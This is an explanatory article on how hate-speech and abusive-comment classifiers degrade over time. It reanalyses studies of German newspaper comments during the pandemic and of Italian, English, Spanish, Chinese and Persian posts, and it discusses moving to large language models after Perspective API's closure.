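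Models can fail badly on parts of the data that their training left out. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) grouped Reddit comments by how a trained model represented them internally. They held back whole groups for testing and kept the share of hate speech equal in the training and test sets. F1 on hate speech was about 82% with a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25% when they held back the groups furthest from the rest. They designed this split to be hard, so the result approximates a worst case and doesn't predict the effect of a news event. They also found no clear surface property of the comments that explained the difficulty. This is more worrying for an editor, because unfamiliar comments may look quite normal to a person.

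### A bound on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after such a change. Let S be the source, here the archive, and T the target, the comments about the new event. The error ε is the share of comments that a classifier h gets wrong. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

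The first term on the right is the error on old comments. For the 1,000-comment example, with its accuracy of 88.7%, it is 0.113.

The second term, half the divergence d, measures how much the comments themselves have changed, regardless of their labels. 𝓗 is the set of all classifiers that the training method could have produced, which for a word-weight model means every possible choice of weights. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the old comments and some share of the new ones, and the term is the largest difference between those shares that any pair can produce. For example, one classifier might flag every comment containing "covid" and another might flag nothing. They never disagree on comments from 2019. If 40% of the new comments contain the word, the two classifiers disagree on that 40%, so the term is at least 0.40. Measuring these disagreements doesn't require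 labelled comments.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in 𝓗 can achieve on old and new comments. If the best classifier gets 3% of the old comments and 5% of the new ones wrong, λ is 0.08. When moderators start deleting what they used to allow, λ is large because no single classifier suits both periods. A fixed vocabulary can also raise λ. If the vocabulary lacks "covid", classifiers can't differ in how they treat that word, which makes the divergence smaller. But if it also lacks "bateaters", no choice of weights will catch the comments in which that word is the only sign of abuse.

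The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h\*. Whenever h gets a new comment wrong, either h\* gets it wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on new comments is at most their rate on old ones plus half the divergence. Whenever they disagree about an old comment, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on old comments is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

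Nobody can know λ without labels for new comments, because it includes the error of h\* on those comments. Two newspapers might receive the same comments about where a virus came from, and one might delete speculation about a laboratory while the other allows it. The divergence is the same for both newspapers because the texts are identical, but λ can differ. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ well wouldn't need to carry over an old model. They tested their theory on Amazon reviews and treated λ as negligible, which was reasonable because people praise books and deep fryers in many of the same words. An editor who has just rewritten the comment rules can't assume λ is negligible.

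Even with every term known, an upper bound doesn't predict how much accuracy the classifier will lose. In the example, the bound is 0.113 + 0.40 + 0.08, or an error of at most about 59%. A program that flags nothing would have an error of 15% at a base rate of 15%. If the comments that mention covid are otherwise like the old ones and the classifier ignores the word, its error stays the same, even though the divergence is at least 0.40.

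Estimating the divergence from a sample of comments adds a further correction to the bound. With the word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type that Ben-David and colleagues had, the correction in their theorem works out at about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The bound also limits only overall error, which, like accuracy, is a poor guide to recall when abuse is rare.

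The divergence may still help to rank changes by risk. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a simple model to tell reviews of two product types apart. The easier this was, the more errors a sentiment classifier made when it was trained on one type and applied to the other. With λ close to zero, most of the risk came from the change in the texts.

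## What did the pandemic do to classifiers trained on a German newspaper's comments?

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic changed what newspaper readers wrote about within a few weeks. Justen and colleagues measured how well classifiers trained on comments from before that change did on comments from after it. One of Germany's largest newspapers gave them 256,173 comments that readers had submitted between 1 November 2018 and 29 June 2020. Moderators had checked each comment before publication and rejected 16,850 (6.6%). The collection includes the rejected comments, which is rare.

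The paper doesn't name the newspaper, but it was probably the Rheinische Post. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, by Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, describes comments from that newspaper over the same months, with the same kind of moderation, and two people worked on both studies. The dataset released with *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* has no dates, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the experiments below.

### The classifier

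Justen and colleagues first dropped accepted comments at random until the two classes were the same size, leaving 33,700 comments. They removed very common words, reduced the rest to base forms and kept the 3,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases as features. They then used TF-IDF to turn each comment into 3,000 numbers, one for each feature. The number is higher the more often the word or phrase occurs in the comment, and lower the more comments contain it. Any word or phrase outside the 3,000 is dropped, as "bateaters" was in the toy classifier.

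The researchers let auto-sklearn choose the algorithm. This program tries combinations of 15 types of classifier and many settings, then merges the best into an ensemble. It had a day to build each model in the first experiment and 12 hours in the second. Using it removes the suspicion that the researchers picked a method that degrades badly over time, but it also means that any two models may differ in algorithm as well as training data.

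### Two training sets and one test

The first experiment compared two models on comments from November 2019 to June 2020. The older model trained only on comments from before that period. The comparison model trained on an equally large random sample from all 20 months, which imitates the usual random split. Justen and colleagues then removed the comparison model's training comments from the test set, so neither model had trained on any test comment.

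Over the whole test period the older model had an F1 of 0.590 and the comparison model 0.632. A random split would therefore have promised about four points more than the older model delivered. The monthly scores vary much more:

| Month | Older: precision | Older: recall | Older: F1 | Comparison: precision | Comparison: recall | Comparison: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.713 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
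| Dec 2019 | 0.690 | 0.653 | 0.621 | 0.719 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Jan 2020 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.651 |
| Feb 2020 | 0.663 | 0.622 | 0.593 | 0.676 | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| Mar 2020 | 0.633 | 0.603 | 0.525 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.642 |
| Apr 2020 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.532 | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| May 2020 | 0.630 | 0.613 | 0.537 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.624 |
| Jun 2020 | 0.604 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.572 |

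Between February and March, the older model's F1 fell from 0.593 to 0.525, while the comparison model's went from 0.636 to 0.642. Both models were tested on the same comments, so March's comments can't simply have been harder for both. The obvious difference is that the comparison model had trained on some comments about the pandemic. Justen and colleagues also conclude that this is why only the older model got worse, and they attribute its drop to new vocabulary and new kinds of abuse.

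They also write that the gap between the models grows as the older training data become more outdated, but the table shows something closer to a single step. From November to February the older model lost 0.062 and the comparison model 0.057, so the gap barely grew. It then jumped to 0.117 in March and was a little smaller in each of the following three months.

Over the full eight months, the older model's score fell by 0.182, from 0.655 to 0.473, while the comparison model's fell by 0.121. Training data that ended too early can't fully explain that second loss. Justen and colleagues suggest that the comparison model suffered from stale data too, because only 32.7% of its training comments came from the test period. That may be part of it, but the scores are also evidence of another cause.

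### Half of the drop in March is a change in the mix

In March the older model had a precision of 0.633, a recall of 0.603 and an F1 of 0.525. F1 for a single class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it can't be lower than both. The columns must therefore be averages over the abusive and clean classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, warn that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One is the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall, which would have given 0.618 in March. The table evidently uses the other, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores.

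Macro-F1 depends on the share of test comments in each class. Justen and colleagues balanced the classes over all 20 months, so a single month can be unbalanced. Their table doesn't give each month's mix, but the averages are enough to calculate it. The calculation that follows isn't in their paper.

Let q be one class's share of the test comments and m the share that the model assigns to that class. With average precision P and average recall R,

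$$\frac{2P-1}{2R-1} = \frac{q(1-q)}{m(1-m)}$$

and with D = (2R − 1) q(1 − q),

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{qm + D}{q+m} + \frac{(1-q)(1-m) + D}{2-q-m}$$

These are two equations with two unknowns. For March, the older model's scores and the comparison model's both give q = 0.38. Both models were tested on the same data, so their values of q should agree, and they do to within about a percentage point in all eight months. This agreement would be unlikely if the columns were not class averages.

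Both models assigned too many comments to one class every month, presumably the same class throughout. That class made up 55% of the test comments in November, about half in January and February, 38% in March and 26% in June. If the older model had treated each class in March as it did in February, the change in class mix alone would have lowered its F1 from 0.593 to about 0.56, more than half of the actual drop. The same change would have lowered the comparison model's F1 from 0.636 to about 0.60, but that model did better on the individual classes in March, which offset the loss. Over the full eight months, the changing mix accounts for about two thirds of the comparison model's loss and just over half of the older model's.

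Average recall doesn't have this problem, because it gives each class a weight of one half regardless of its size. On this measure, the older model fell only from 0.622 to 0.603 between February and March, while the comparison model rose from 0.651 to 0.677. The gap between them averaged 2.7 points from November to February and 5.8 points from March to June. The smallest gap in the later period (4.5 points, in April) was larger than the largest in the earlier one (4.1 points, in December). The shock is therefore probably real, but it seems closer to three points of average recall than to the seven-point drop in F1.

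Even the three-point gap between the models is uncertain, because the test set was small. If the comparison model was trained on a random 67.3% of the 33,700 balanced comments, as the 32.7% figure implies, its training data included about two thirds of the comments from the test period. That leaves around 3,600 comments for testing, or 450 a month. With so few, a model's average recall for one month has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. No one has explained why the gap was only 0.4 points in January.

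### More missed abuse or more false alarms?

An editor would want to know what kind of mistake the older model made more often in March, and class averages can't answer that. The same scores fit two quite different classifiers, depending on which class was shrinking:

| Shrinking class | Abuse caught, Feb → Mar | Clean comments flagged, Feb → Mar |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 88% → 89% | 63% → 68% |
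| Clean | 37% → 32% | 12% → 11% |

In the first case, the older model still caught nearly all the abuse but also flagged two thirds of the harmless comments. In the second, it missed even more abuse than before. The monthly table therefore does not show whether the pandemic lowered recall on abusive comments.

Undoing the balancing gives the share of all comments that moderators rejected, but the result depends on which class shrank. If the abusive class shrank, the rejection rate fell from about 6% in February to 2.5% in June, perhaps because the pandemic brought in many readers with harmless questions about masks and school closures. If the clean class shrank, the rate rose from about 7% to 16%, which would be roughly the peak that Shekhar and colleagues found at Večernji List. In either case, the base rate of abusive comments changed a lot, unless the moderation changed instead.

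The newspaper's moderators may have changed their standards. DemoResilDigital's *New article*, a notice from a research group in Münster, summarises a study of the comment forum at Spiegel Online, where moderators rejected more than a third of the comments. Swear words were a reason to block a comment there only in connection with politically sensitive topics. If the newspaper's moderators worked similarly, the same insult might have passed under an article about a virus in January and led to a rejection in May, once masks and lockdowns had become politically contentious. For a model that reads only the comment, that would be concept shift. The comparison model could have learned some of this change from its newer labels, so the gap between the two models may partly reflect new standards rather than new words.

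### The new words

To support their explanation, Justen and colleagues list, for every two months of the test period, the most frequent words that had not appeared before it. In November and December 2019 the top word was "judaslohn" (a traitor's pay), with 58 uses. In January and February "kemmerich" appeared 227 times. It is the name of a politician whom Thuringia's parliament had elected premier with far-right votes. "Hanau", where a gunman murdered nine people in a racist attack, and "corona" appeared 123 times each. The list also includes "himmelslatern" and "affenhaus", because sky lanterns had set fire to the monkey house at Krefeld zoo. Krefeld is in the Rheinische Post's home region, which fits the guess that the comments came from that newspaper.

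In March and April "corona" appeared 3,019 times, followed by "coronavirus", "covid" and the stem of "virologist". The list also includes "maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks), "hamsterkauf" (panic buying) and "drost", the software's shortened form of the virologist Christian Drosten's surname. In May and June "corona" still appeared 2,426 times. Some other entries are probably the names of frequent commenters.

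The older model had no training examples for "kemmerich" or "hanau" either, yet the gap between the models was no wider than usual in January and February. Ordinary news seems to introduce new words regularly with little harm to a classifier. The pandemic was different because its top new word was 13 times as frequent as the top new word of the previous two months, and because people kept discussing it.

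However, the lists count words in all comments without separating the rejected ones. They show that readers were discussing a new subject, but not that the older model's extra mistakes were on comments about it. Comparing the two models' errors on comments with and without the new words would test this, but Justen and colleagues don't report that comparison. If the gap between the models were just as wide for comments about football, new vocabulary couldn't be the main cause.

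It also matters when the 3,000 features were fixed, which the paper doesn't make clear. It excludes words with fewer than five uses "in the dataset", which may mean the whole collection or only each model's training part. If it means the whole collection, later comments influenced the older model's vocabulary. "Corona" would then have been a feature with no training examples. A word like "mask", rare in 2019 and common in 2020, could have been included because of the pandemic, and the older model could have learned something from its few early uses. A newsroom in 2019 couldn't have known to include it. The effect is probably small, and it could help or hurt the older model, since each useless pandemic word takes the place of one that might have helped.

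### Forwards and backwards in time

For the second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the 20 months into five blocks of four months and reduced each to 5,007 comments, the size of the smallest block. They trained a model on each block and tested it on the others. To test within a block, they trained on 80% of its comments and tested on the rest.

Scores generally fell as the training and test blocks got further apart, but mainly when the test block came later. Models tested on later blocks lost up to 0.31 of F1, while those tested on earlier blocks lost little or nothing. Justen and colleagues suggest that this is because older subjects stay in the news. Readers in 2020 still wrote about refugees and the climate, so a model trained on their comments also had examples of those subjects, whereas a model trained on comments from 2019 had no examples about the pandemic.

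That is plausible, but the design favours the backward direction. Four of the ten forward tests test on the block from March to June 2020, which Justen and colleagues single out for its low scores. None of the ten backward tests can do so, because there is no later block to train on. By the calculation above, this block also has the most lopsided classes, which alone would lower many models' macro-F1. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from one difficult test block. The finding that a classifier can degrade significantly in as little as four months has the same weakness, since the monthly table shows no such effect for the four months before the pandemic.

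Justen and colleagues also measured how similar the blocks' vocabularies were. They ranked the words in each block by TF-IDF and calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of words and d the difference between a word's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. With only five words, if the last one jumps to first place and the others each slip by one, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0. In a list of 3,000 words the same jump from last to first leaves ρ at 0.998. So "corona" by itself could hardly have affected the result, however often people wrote it. The correlation did fall as blocks got further apart, and it was low for the pandemic block, which means that a great many words had moved.

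The correlation between two blocks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why models lost more going forwards. It is also rather crude. Kilgarriff studied ways of comparing collections of text by their word frequencies, and found that a measure based on the chi-square statistic did better than one based on ranks. He also argued that the similarity of two collections means little unless one knows how varied each is. For a newspaper, that would mean first comparing two random halves of the same four months, to see how low the correlation gets when nothing has changed.

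### How far the result carries

An editor can't tell from the gap between the older model and the comparison model how much performance regular retraining would have recovered. Only a third of the comparison model's training comments came from the test period, so a model trained entirely on recent comments might have beaten the older one by more. On the other hand, its training set included comments written after the ones it was tested on, sometimes perhaps from the same discussion, and a newsroom can't train on future comments.

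The monthly gaps in F1 also average 0.066, more than the overall gap of 0.042. Uneven numbers of comments across months may explain some of the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

Word-count models were no longer the best available even then. Assenmacher and colleagues trained German versions of BERT on the Rheinische Post's comments, and these clearly outperformed models like those Justen and colleagues used. With the moderators' decisions as labels, the best one reached an AUROC of 0.791, which is the chance that it scores a random rejected comment higher than a random accepted one. With labels from crowd workers, it reached 0.914. Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that moderators may use information that isn't in the text, such as which accounts cause trouble, which would limit any text classifier at this newspaper, however recent its training data. They didn't test how BERT's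 performance changed over time.

Other researchers could at least check the ordinary decline in a classifier's performance over time, using the Der Standard comments from Krejca and colleagues' work. Each post has a time stamp and a deletion status, which is all the design needs. But the comments date from before 2018, so they can't show what a pandemic does.

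## How large is the loss over time in other data?

After the pandemic started, the German newspaper's older model trailed the comparison model by about six points of average recall. On other data, researchers have reported losses from half a point of F1 to 17 points. Much of that spread comes from how they collected and split the posts, and in one frequently cited case a change in the base rate explains nearly all of the loss. The posts come from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, so these losses are only a rough guide to what to expect on newspaper comments.

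### Italian tweets, one month at a time

The website Contro l'odio ("Against Hate") has tracked hate speech against migrants, Muslims and Roma on Italian Twitter since 2018, using a classifier trained on older tweets. Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, tested how well such a classifier holds up. They trained two models on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017. One was a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier, and the other was AlBERTo, a version of BERT that had learned from Italian tweets. They tested both on about 2,000 newly labelled tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. AlBERTo's results were as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the published precision, recall and share of hate:

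| Month | Hateful share | F1 on hate | Macro-F1 | Hate caught | Clean tweets flagged | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2018 | 32.5% | 0.557 | 0.680 | 54% | 17% | 0.68 |
| Oct 2018 | 17.1% | 0.503 | 0.674 | 69% | 21% | 0.74 |
| Nov 2018 | 15.8% | 0.448 | 0.642 | 64% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Dec 2018 | 15.9% | 0.445 | 0.628 | 70% | 27% | 0.72 |
| Jan 2019 | 9.8% | 0.360 | 0.610 | 63% | 20% | 0.72 |
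| Feb 2019 | 8.6% | 0.330 | 0.587 | 71% | 24% | 0.73 |

AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.227 in six months, and the support vector machine's fell by 0.284. Franzese and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hate speech models degrade sharply when the test data are far from the training data in time. But the share of hateful tweets also fell by almost three quarters. If AlBERTo had kept its September recall and false positive rate, that change alone would have lowered its F1 to 0.32, slightly below the actual 0.330. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the support vector machine, against an actual 0.256. Average recall, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was higher in February than in September for both models. A falling base rate also explains most of the decline that Di Bonaventura and colleagues found on hateful Reddit posts.

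This doesn't show that the models had kept their performance since training. The first test came at least eight months after the last training tweets, so any loss could have happened before September. Florio and colleagues also suspect that the later tweets differed from the examples in the annotators' guidelines, which could have made the labelling inconsistent. If the annotators overlooked new kinds of hate, some of the February tweets counted as AlBERTo's false alarms were hateful.

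Florio and colleagues attribute the decline to fast-changing topics. They compared how often each word appeared in a month's tweets and in the training data. The words that stood out changed almost every month, and in January 2019 they were mostly about a rescue ship that the Italian government had refused to let into port. The words most typical of hateful tweets also varied, but some recurred, such as "feccia" (scum) and "parassiti" (parasites). A model can recognise those words whatever is in the news, which may be why average recall held up.

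### Should old comments stay in the training set?

Florio and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the models up to date. A sliding window trains on the previous month only, here about 2,000 tweets. A growing window trains on everything from September 2018 up to the month before the test, which came to almost 10,000 tweets by February. For AlBERTo, both beat the fixed training set in every month on macro-F1. In February the fixed set gave 0.587, the sliding window 0.673 and the growing window 0.679. One month of recent tweets was therefore worth more on this measure than five times as many old ones. (From November on, the paper's F1 on hate for the sliding window repeats the figures for the fixed set, apparently by mistake, so macro-F1 is the safer comparison.)

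The newer models did better mainly because they flagged fewer tweets. In February the growing-window model flagged 9% of the clean tweets, while the fixed model flagged 24%, but it also caught less of the hate, 54% compared with 71%. Averaged over hateful and clean tweets, their recall was almost the same. Which model suits a newsroom better depends on whether its software blocks comments automatically. Raising the old model's threshold would also have reduced its false alarms, but Florio and colleagues didn't test whether it would then have done as well as the newer models.

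Adding the 11,009 old tweets to the growing window helped AlBERTo in October, when it had only one month of recent data. From November on, adding them lowered its macro-F1 by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Florio and colleagues conclude that training data for AlBERTo should be at most about six months old. This limit is partly a guess, because they had no tweets from the first eight months of 2018 to test it with. The old tweets helped the support vector machine for three months and made it worse in the last two.

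### Five datasets with the base rate held constant

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random splits with time splits on five datasets in four languages in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. For the time split, they sorted the abusive and the clean posts separately by date, then trained on the oldest 70% of each and tested on the newest 15%. This keeps the share of abuse the same in training and testing, which avoids the problem of changing base rates. But the two classes can cover different dates, so some clean training posts may be newer than some abusive test posts.

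The table gives macro-F1 for versions of BERT adapted to each dataset. The English version was RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than the original BERT. The last column gives the change for logistic regression, a model that assigns a weight to each word.

| Dataset | Period | Random split | Time split | Change | Word-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | Apr 2013 – Jan 2016 | 83.3 | 66.3 | −16.9 | −16.0 |
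| Italian, migrants, Muslims and Roma | Feb 2015 – Apr 2017 | 74.9 | 65.1 | −9.7 | −3.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | Feb – Dec 2017 | 73.4 | 72.7 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Chinese, sexism | Apr 2012 – Jun 2020 | 77.5 | 76.8 | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days in 2017 | 88.5 | 88.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

Jin and colleagues write that longer time spans lead to larger losses. But the Chinese dataset covers by far the longest period and has one of the smallest losses. They attribute this to its narrow subject and to its creators' use of general search terms such as "feminism", which meant that the newest posts were about much the same things as the oldest. With only five datasets, one exception like this considerably weakens the evidence that losses grow with time span.

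New vocabulary doesn't explain the ranking very well either. Jin and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test words with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. Switching from a random to a time split lowered the coefficient by 0.032 for the Chinese posts and by only 0.017 for the Italian ones, although the Italian model lost 14 times as much F1 as the Chinese model. Which words are new probably matters more than how many are new.

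The Italian result is also less certain than the size of the loss suggests. After downloading the tweets again and removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues had 3,962 of the original 6,928 left. Judging by the model's published scores, only about 80 of the 506 test tweets were hateful. The tweets also seem to come from the same annotation project as part of Florio and colleagues' training data, so the two Italian studies are not fully independent.

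### The cooking show behind the largest loss

The 17-point loss comes from a dataset of tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. They collected the tweets by searching for terms related to religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, and one of their search terms was the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules. When Jin and colleagues split the data by time, most of the abusive test tweets were about that show. The word most strongly associated with abuse was "sexist" in the training set and "kat", the name of a contestant, in the test set.

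This resembles what happens when a news event brings new names into the comments. The model usually missed tweets attacking Kat, but it did better when they also contained a word such as "girls" or "her". However, the show dominates the test set because Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets about it. A newspaper's moderators get comments on every article, so a single subject would rarely make up such a large share of the abuse.

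Some of the labels are also questionable. The tweet "Kat on #mkr is such a horrible person" counts as abusive because the annotators had labelled it sexist. Jin and colleagues explain that the annotators knew the show and could recognise hostility towards its contestants. But the tweet contains nothing specific to women, and many moderators would probably let it pass. Ushio and Camacho-Collados quote another tweet from the same collection that is labelled as hate, "Zebra undies #MKR chic in pink dress". A model that gets such tweets wrong has failed to learn these annotators' habits, but it has not necessarily missed hate speech.

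Neither study reports how many accounts wrote the abusive tweets. If a few people wrote most of them, a random split would put the same people's tweets in both the training and test sets, and the model could score well by recognising their style. A time split would reduce that advantage. Part of the 17-point loss would then come from an inflated random-split score and wouldn't reflect a decline that a newsroom would see after launch.

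Jin and colleagues also checked whether the later tweets were simply harder. They had OpenAssistant, a language model with 30 billion parameters, label both test sets without any training on the dataset. It scored 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the later one, so the later tweets were easier for it. Jin and colleagues think this may be because more of the later tweets contained a swear word (8.4% against 5.6%). OpenAssistant's training data may also have included information about the show, since it was trained years after the tweets were posted. Either way, general difficulty is unlikely to have caused the trained models' loss.

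To reduce the loss, Jin and colleagues tried deleting words tied to particular topics, mostly names and hashtags from the show. They used a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 English hate and toxicity datasets. Its score was 12.9 points lower on later tweets than on the random split without the deletions, and 9.9 points lower with the best-performing set of deletions. Almost all of that change came from the random split, where the score fell from 87.6 to 85.0. The score on later tweets rose only from 74.7 to 75.0. A newsroom that judged the deletions by the gap between the two splits would therefore credit them with an improvement of three points instead of 0.3.

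### A loss within days

Ushio and Camacho-Collados used part of the same dataset for their hate speech test, so it doesn't independently confirm Jin and colleagues' result. One tweet, whose author wants to slap a contestant "back to WA", appears in both papers. Jin and colleagues' model labelled it correctly even with a time split. In the other study, all 30 runs got it wrong unless the training data included tweets from the test period. Jin and colleagues had about five times as many training tweets, which may explain the difference.

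The second study is better designed, though. Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested every model on the same tweets, so any difference in difficulty cancels out. They trained half of the models only on earlier tweets, and the other half on an equally large mix of earlier tweets and tweets from the test period, excluding the test tweets themselves. Training without tweets from the test period lowered accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across ten language models.

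Training ended on 3 March 2015, and the test tweets date from 4 to 14 March. The models lost those 4.5 points within 11 days, which is too short for English to have changed much. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found 15 tweets that all 30 runs got wrong without recent training data and right with it. The two they print are about My Kitchen Rules, a television show whose contestants can change in that time.

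Part of the 4.5 points again comes from a change in the share of hate, which was higher in the training sets with recent tweets than in those without. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados made the shares equal, the average relative gain from recent data fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and two of the ten models did slightly better without recent data. They balanced the sets by discarding tweets, which left the models trained on recent tweets with less data, so 3.1% may be too low.

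They ran the same comparison on four other tasks. The loss was 2.4 points of F1 for finding names in tweets, 1.7 points of accuracy for deciding which meaning of a name a tweet refers to, and 0.8 points for sorting tweets by topic. There was no loss for telling positive from negative sentiment, even though the sentiment test began a year after training ended. The words people use to express delight and annoyance change little from year to year, unlike the names of the people they hate, which change with the news.

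### Does newer background text help?

A model such as BERT learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, before it is trained on labelled examples. A newsroom could pretrain a model again on recent comments without paying anyone to label them. Researchers disagree on whether this helps. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models pretrained on text from the relevant field were less sensitive to time. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found no benefit from pretraining on newer text.

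The study compared models whose pretraining text covered the test period with models whose text ended earlier. If newer pretraining text reduced the loss over time, recent labels should have helped the first group less. This happened only for finding names, where recent labels improved results by 3.5% in the first group and 3.8% in the second. Recent labels helped the first group more for the meaning of names (2.1% against 1.9%) and for topics (2.0% against 0.6%). The groups also contained different models, so small differences between them mean little.

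This comparison wasn't possible for hate speech because the pretraining text of all ten models extended past March 2015. That text could have included material about the show's contestants, yet the models still did worse without labelled tweets from those 11 days. Even if pretraining teaches a model who Kat is, it can't teach the model that these annotators count insults against her as sexism. Newer pretraining text might help more for a newspaper whose moderators label by an explicit and stable rule.

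### Ten years of Persian tweets

Few datasets are long enough to show what happens after five years or more. One is in *ParsHate*, for which Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. They tested a version of the language model Llama 3 trained on other tweets, from 2020 to early 2023, to detect hate. The test therefore runs backwards, from newer training data to older test data. The model's F1 was 88.4 on tweets from 2022 and 57.9 on those from 2013.

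The age of the training data doesn't explain most of that 30-point difference. Bokaei and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on tweets from all ten years, and it scored 90.3 on the 2022 tweets and 64.0 on the 2013 tweets. The early tweets were harder even for a model trained on tweets from the same period. Their vocabulary was more varied, and a smaller share of them were hateful (by the paper's figures, roughly 18% in 2013, compared with almost half in the peak year).

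The gap between the two models is a better measure of the effect of time. It averages 8.2 points for 2013 to 2017 and 0.4 points for 2018 to 2022. For 2018 and 2019, the two years just before the first model's training data began, it is about three points. The gap in recall averages 12.5 points for 2013 to 2017. The paper reports its scores as macro-F1, but some recall values are well below 50%, which would be worse than guessing if they were averages over both classes. They more likely describe the hateful class alone.

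Each yearly score comes from about 200 test tweets, a fifth of that year's tweets, so scores for single years are unreliable. In 2021 the model trained on all years did worse than the other model. The two models were also trained on different collections with different annotators, although their similar scores on recent tweets suggest that the annotators agreed on what hate is. Justen and colleagues found little or no loss when testing on German comments older than the training data, but their blocks were at most 16 months apart.

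### What range is plausible?

For a newspaper that keeps the same rules and has no dominant new story, a loss of zero to three points over a year or two seems a fair estimate. The Spanish tweets and the most recent Persian ones fit that range, as does the 2.7-point gap in average recall at the German newspaper before the pandemic. When a new subject takes over, four to ten points is more realistic. The 4.5 points from Ushio and Camacho-Collados, the gap of about six points during the pandemic and the Italian loss of almost ten all fall within that range. These figures mix accuracy, F1 and average recall, so the limits are approximate. A loss of seventeen points is possible, but the only example depends on one television show and some odd labels.

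Recall on abusive posts can fall much further than these averages. In Jin and colleagues' Spanish data, macro-F1 fell by only 0.8 points, but recall on hate fell from 55% to 42%. Precision rose from 66% to 84%, so the model flagged hate more sparingly, and a lower threshold might have recovered much of the loss. In the Italian data, recall on hate fell from 50% to 31% and precision also fell, which suggests that the model had become worse at distinguishing the two classes. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, recall on abuse fell from 84% to 40% for the version of RoBERTa with extra hate speech training, though the model's overall scores imply that the second figure should be about 47%. Even at 47%, the model missed more than half of the abuse in the later tweets, compared with about a sixth in the random test.

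## Do large language models avoid the problem?

Many newsrooms will soon need a new classifier, because Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw won't help its users move to another service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend switching to a general large language model.

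A large language model doesn't learn what counts as abuse from one newspaper's archive, so it isn't tied to the events that archive covers. But its training text also ends on some date, so it doesn't cover later events. The provider may also replace the model without telling anyone, as has already happened to users of Perspective.

### A classifier that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs change. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that users couldn't stay on an old version and had no list of changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it couldn't announce them all.

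In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. The collection's creators had used Perspective's earlier scores to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. When rescored in February 2023, only 5,228 sentences were in the top quarter. The first part of each sentence also has its own score, and the number of these openings that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper says 49%).

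A site that used a threshold of 0.5 throughout would have flagged about half as many of these texts in 2023 as in 2020, even if its readers and moderators had not changed their behaviour. An editor watching the share of flagged comments might well have concluded that the discussion had become more polite. Whether the new version was better is unclear, because Pozzobon and colleagues compared the two sets of scores with each other and not with human labels. Jigsaw may have removed false alarms, or the model may have begun to miss more abuse.

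Switching to a language model doesn't remove this risk. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues note that the model under that name may change. They recommend open-weight models, which users can download and keep. A newsroom also has to record its instructions to the model, since rewording them can change the decisions as much as an update does.

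### Rules in the prompt

The usual way to moderate with a language model is to put the task, the newspaper's rules and the comment into one text, called a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a probability:

$$\text{score}(x) = P_\theta(\text{violation} \mid \text{task}, \text{rules}, x)$$

When an editor changes the rules, a large language model's score for a comment can change while its parameters stay the same, so nobody has to relabel old comments and retrain the model. The newsroom still has to choose a threshold.

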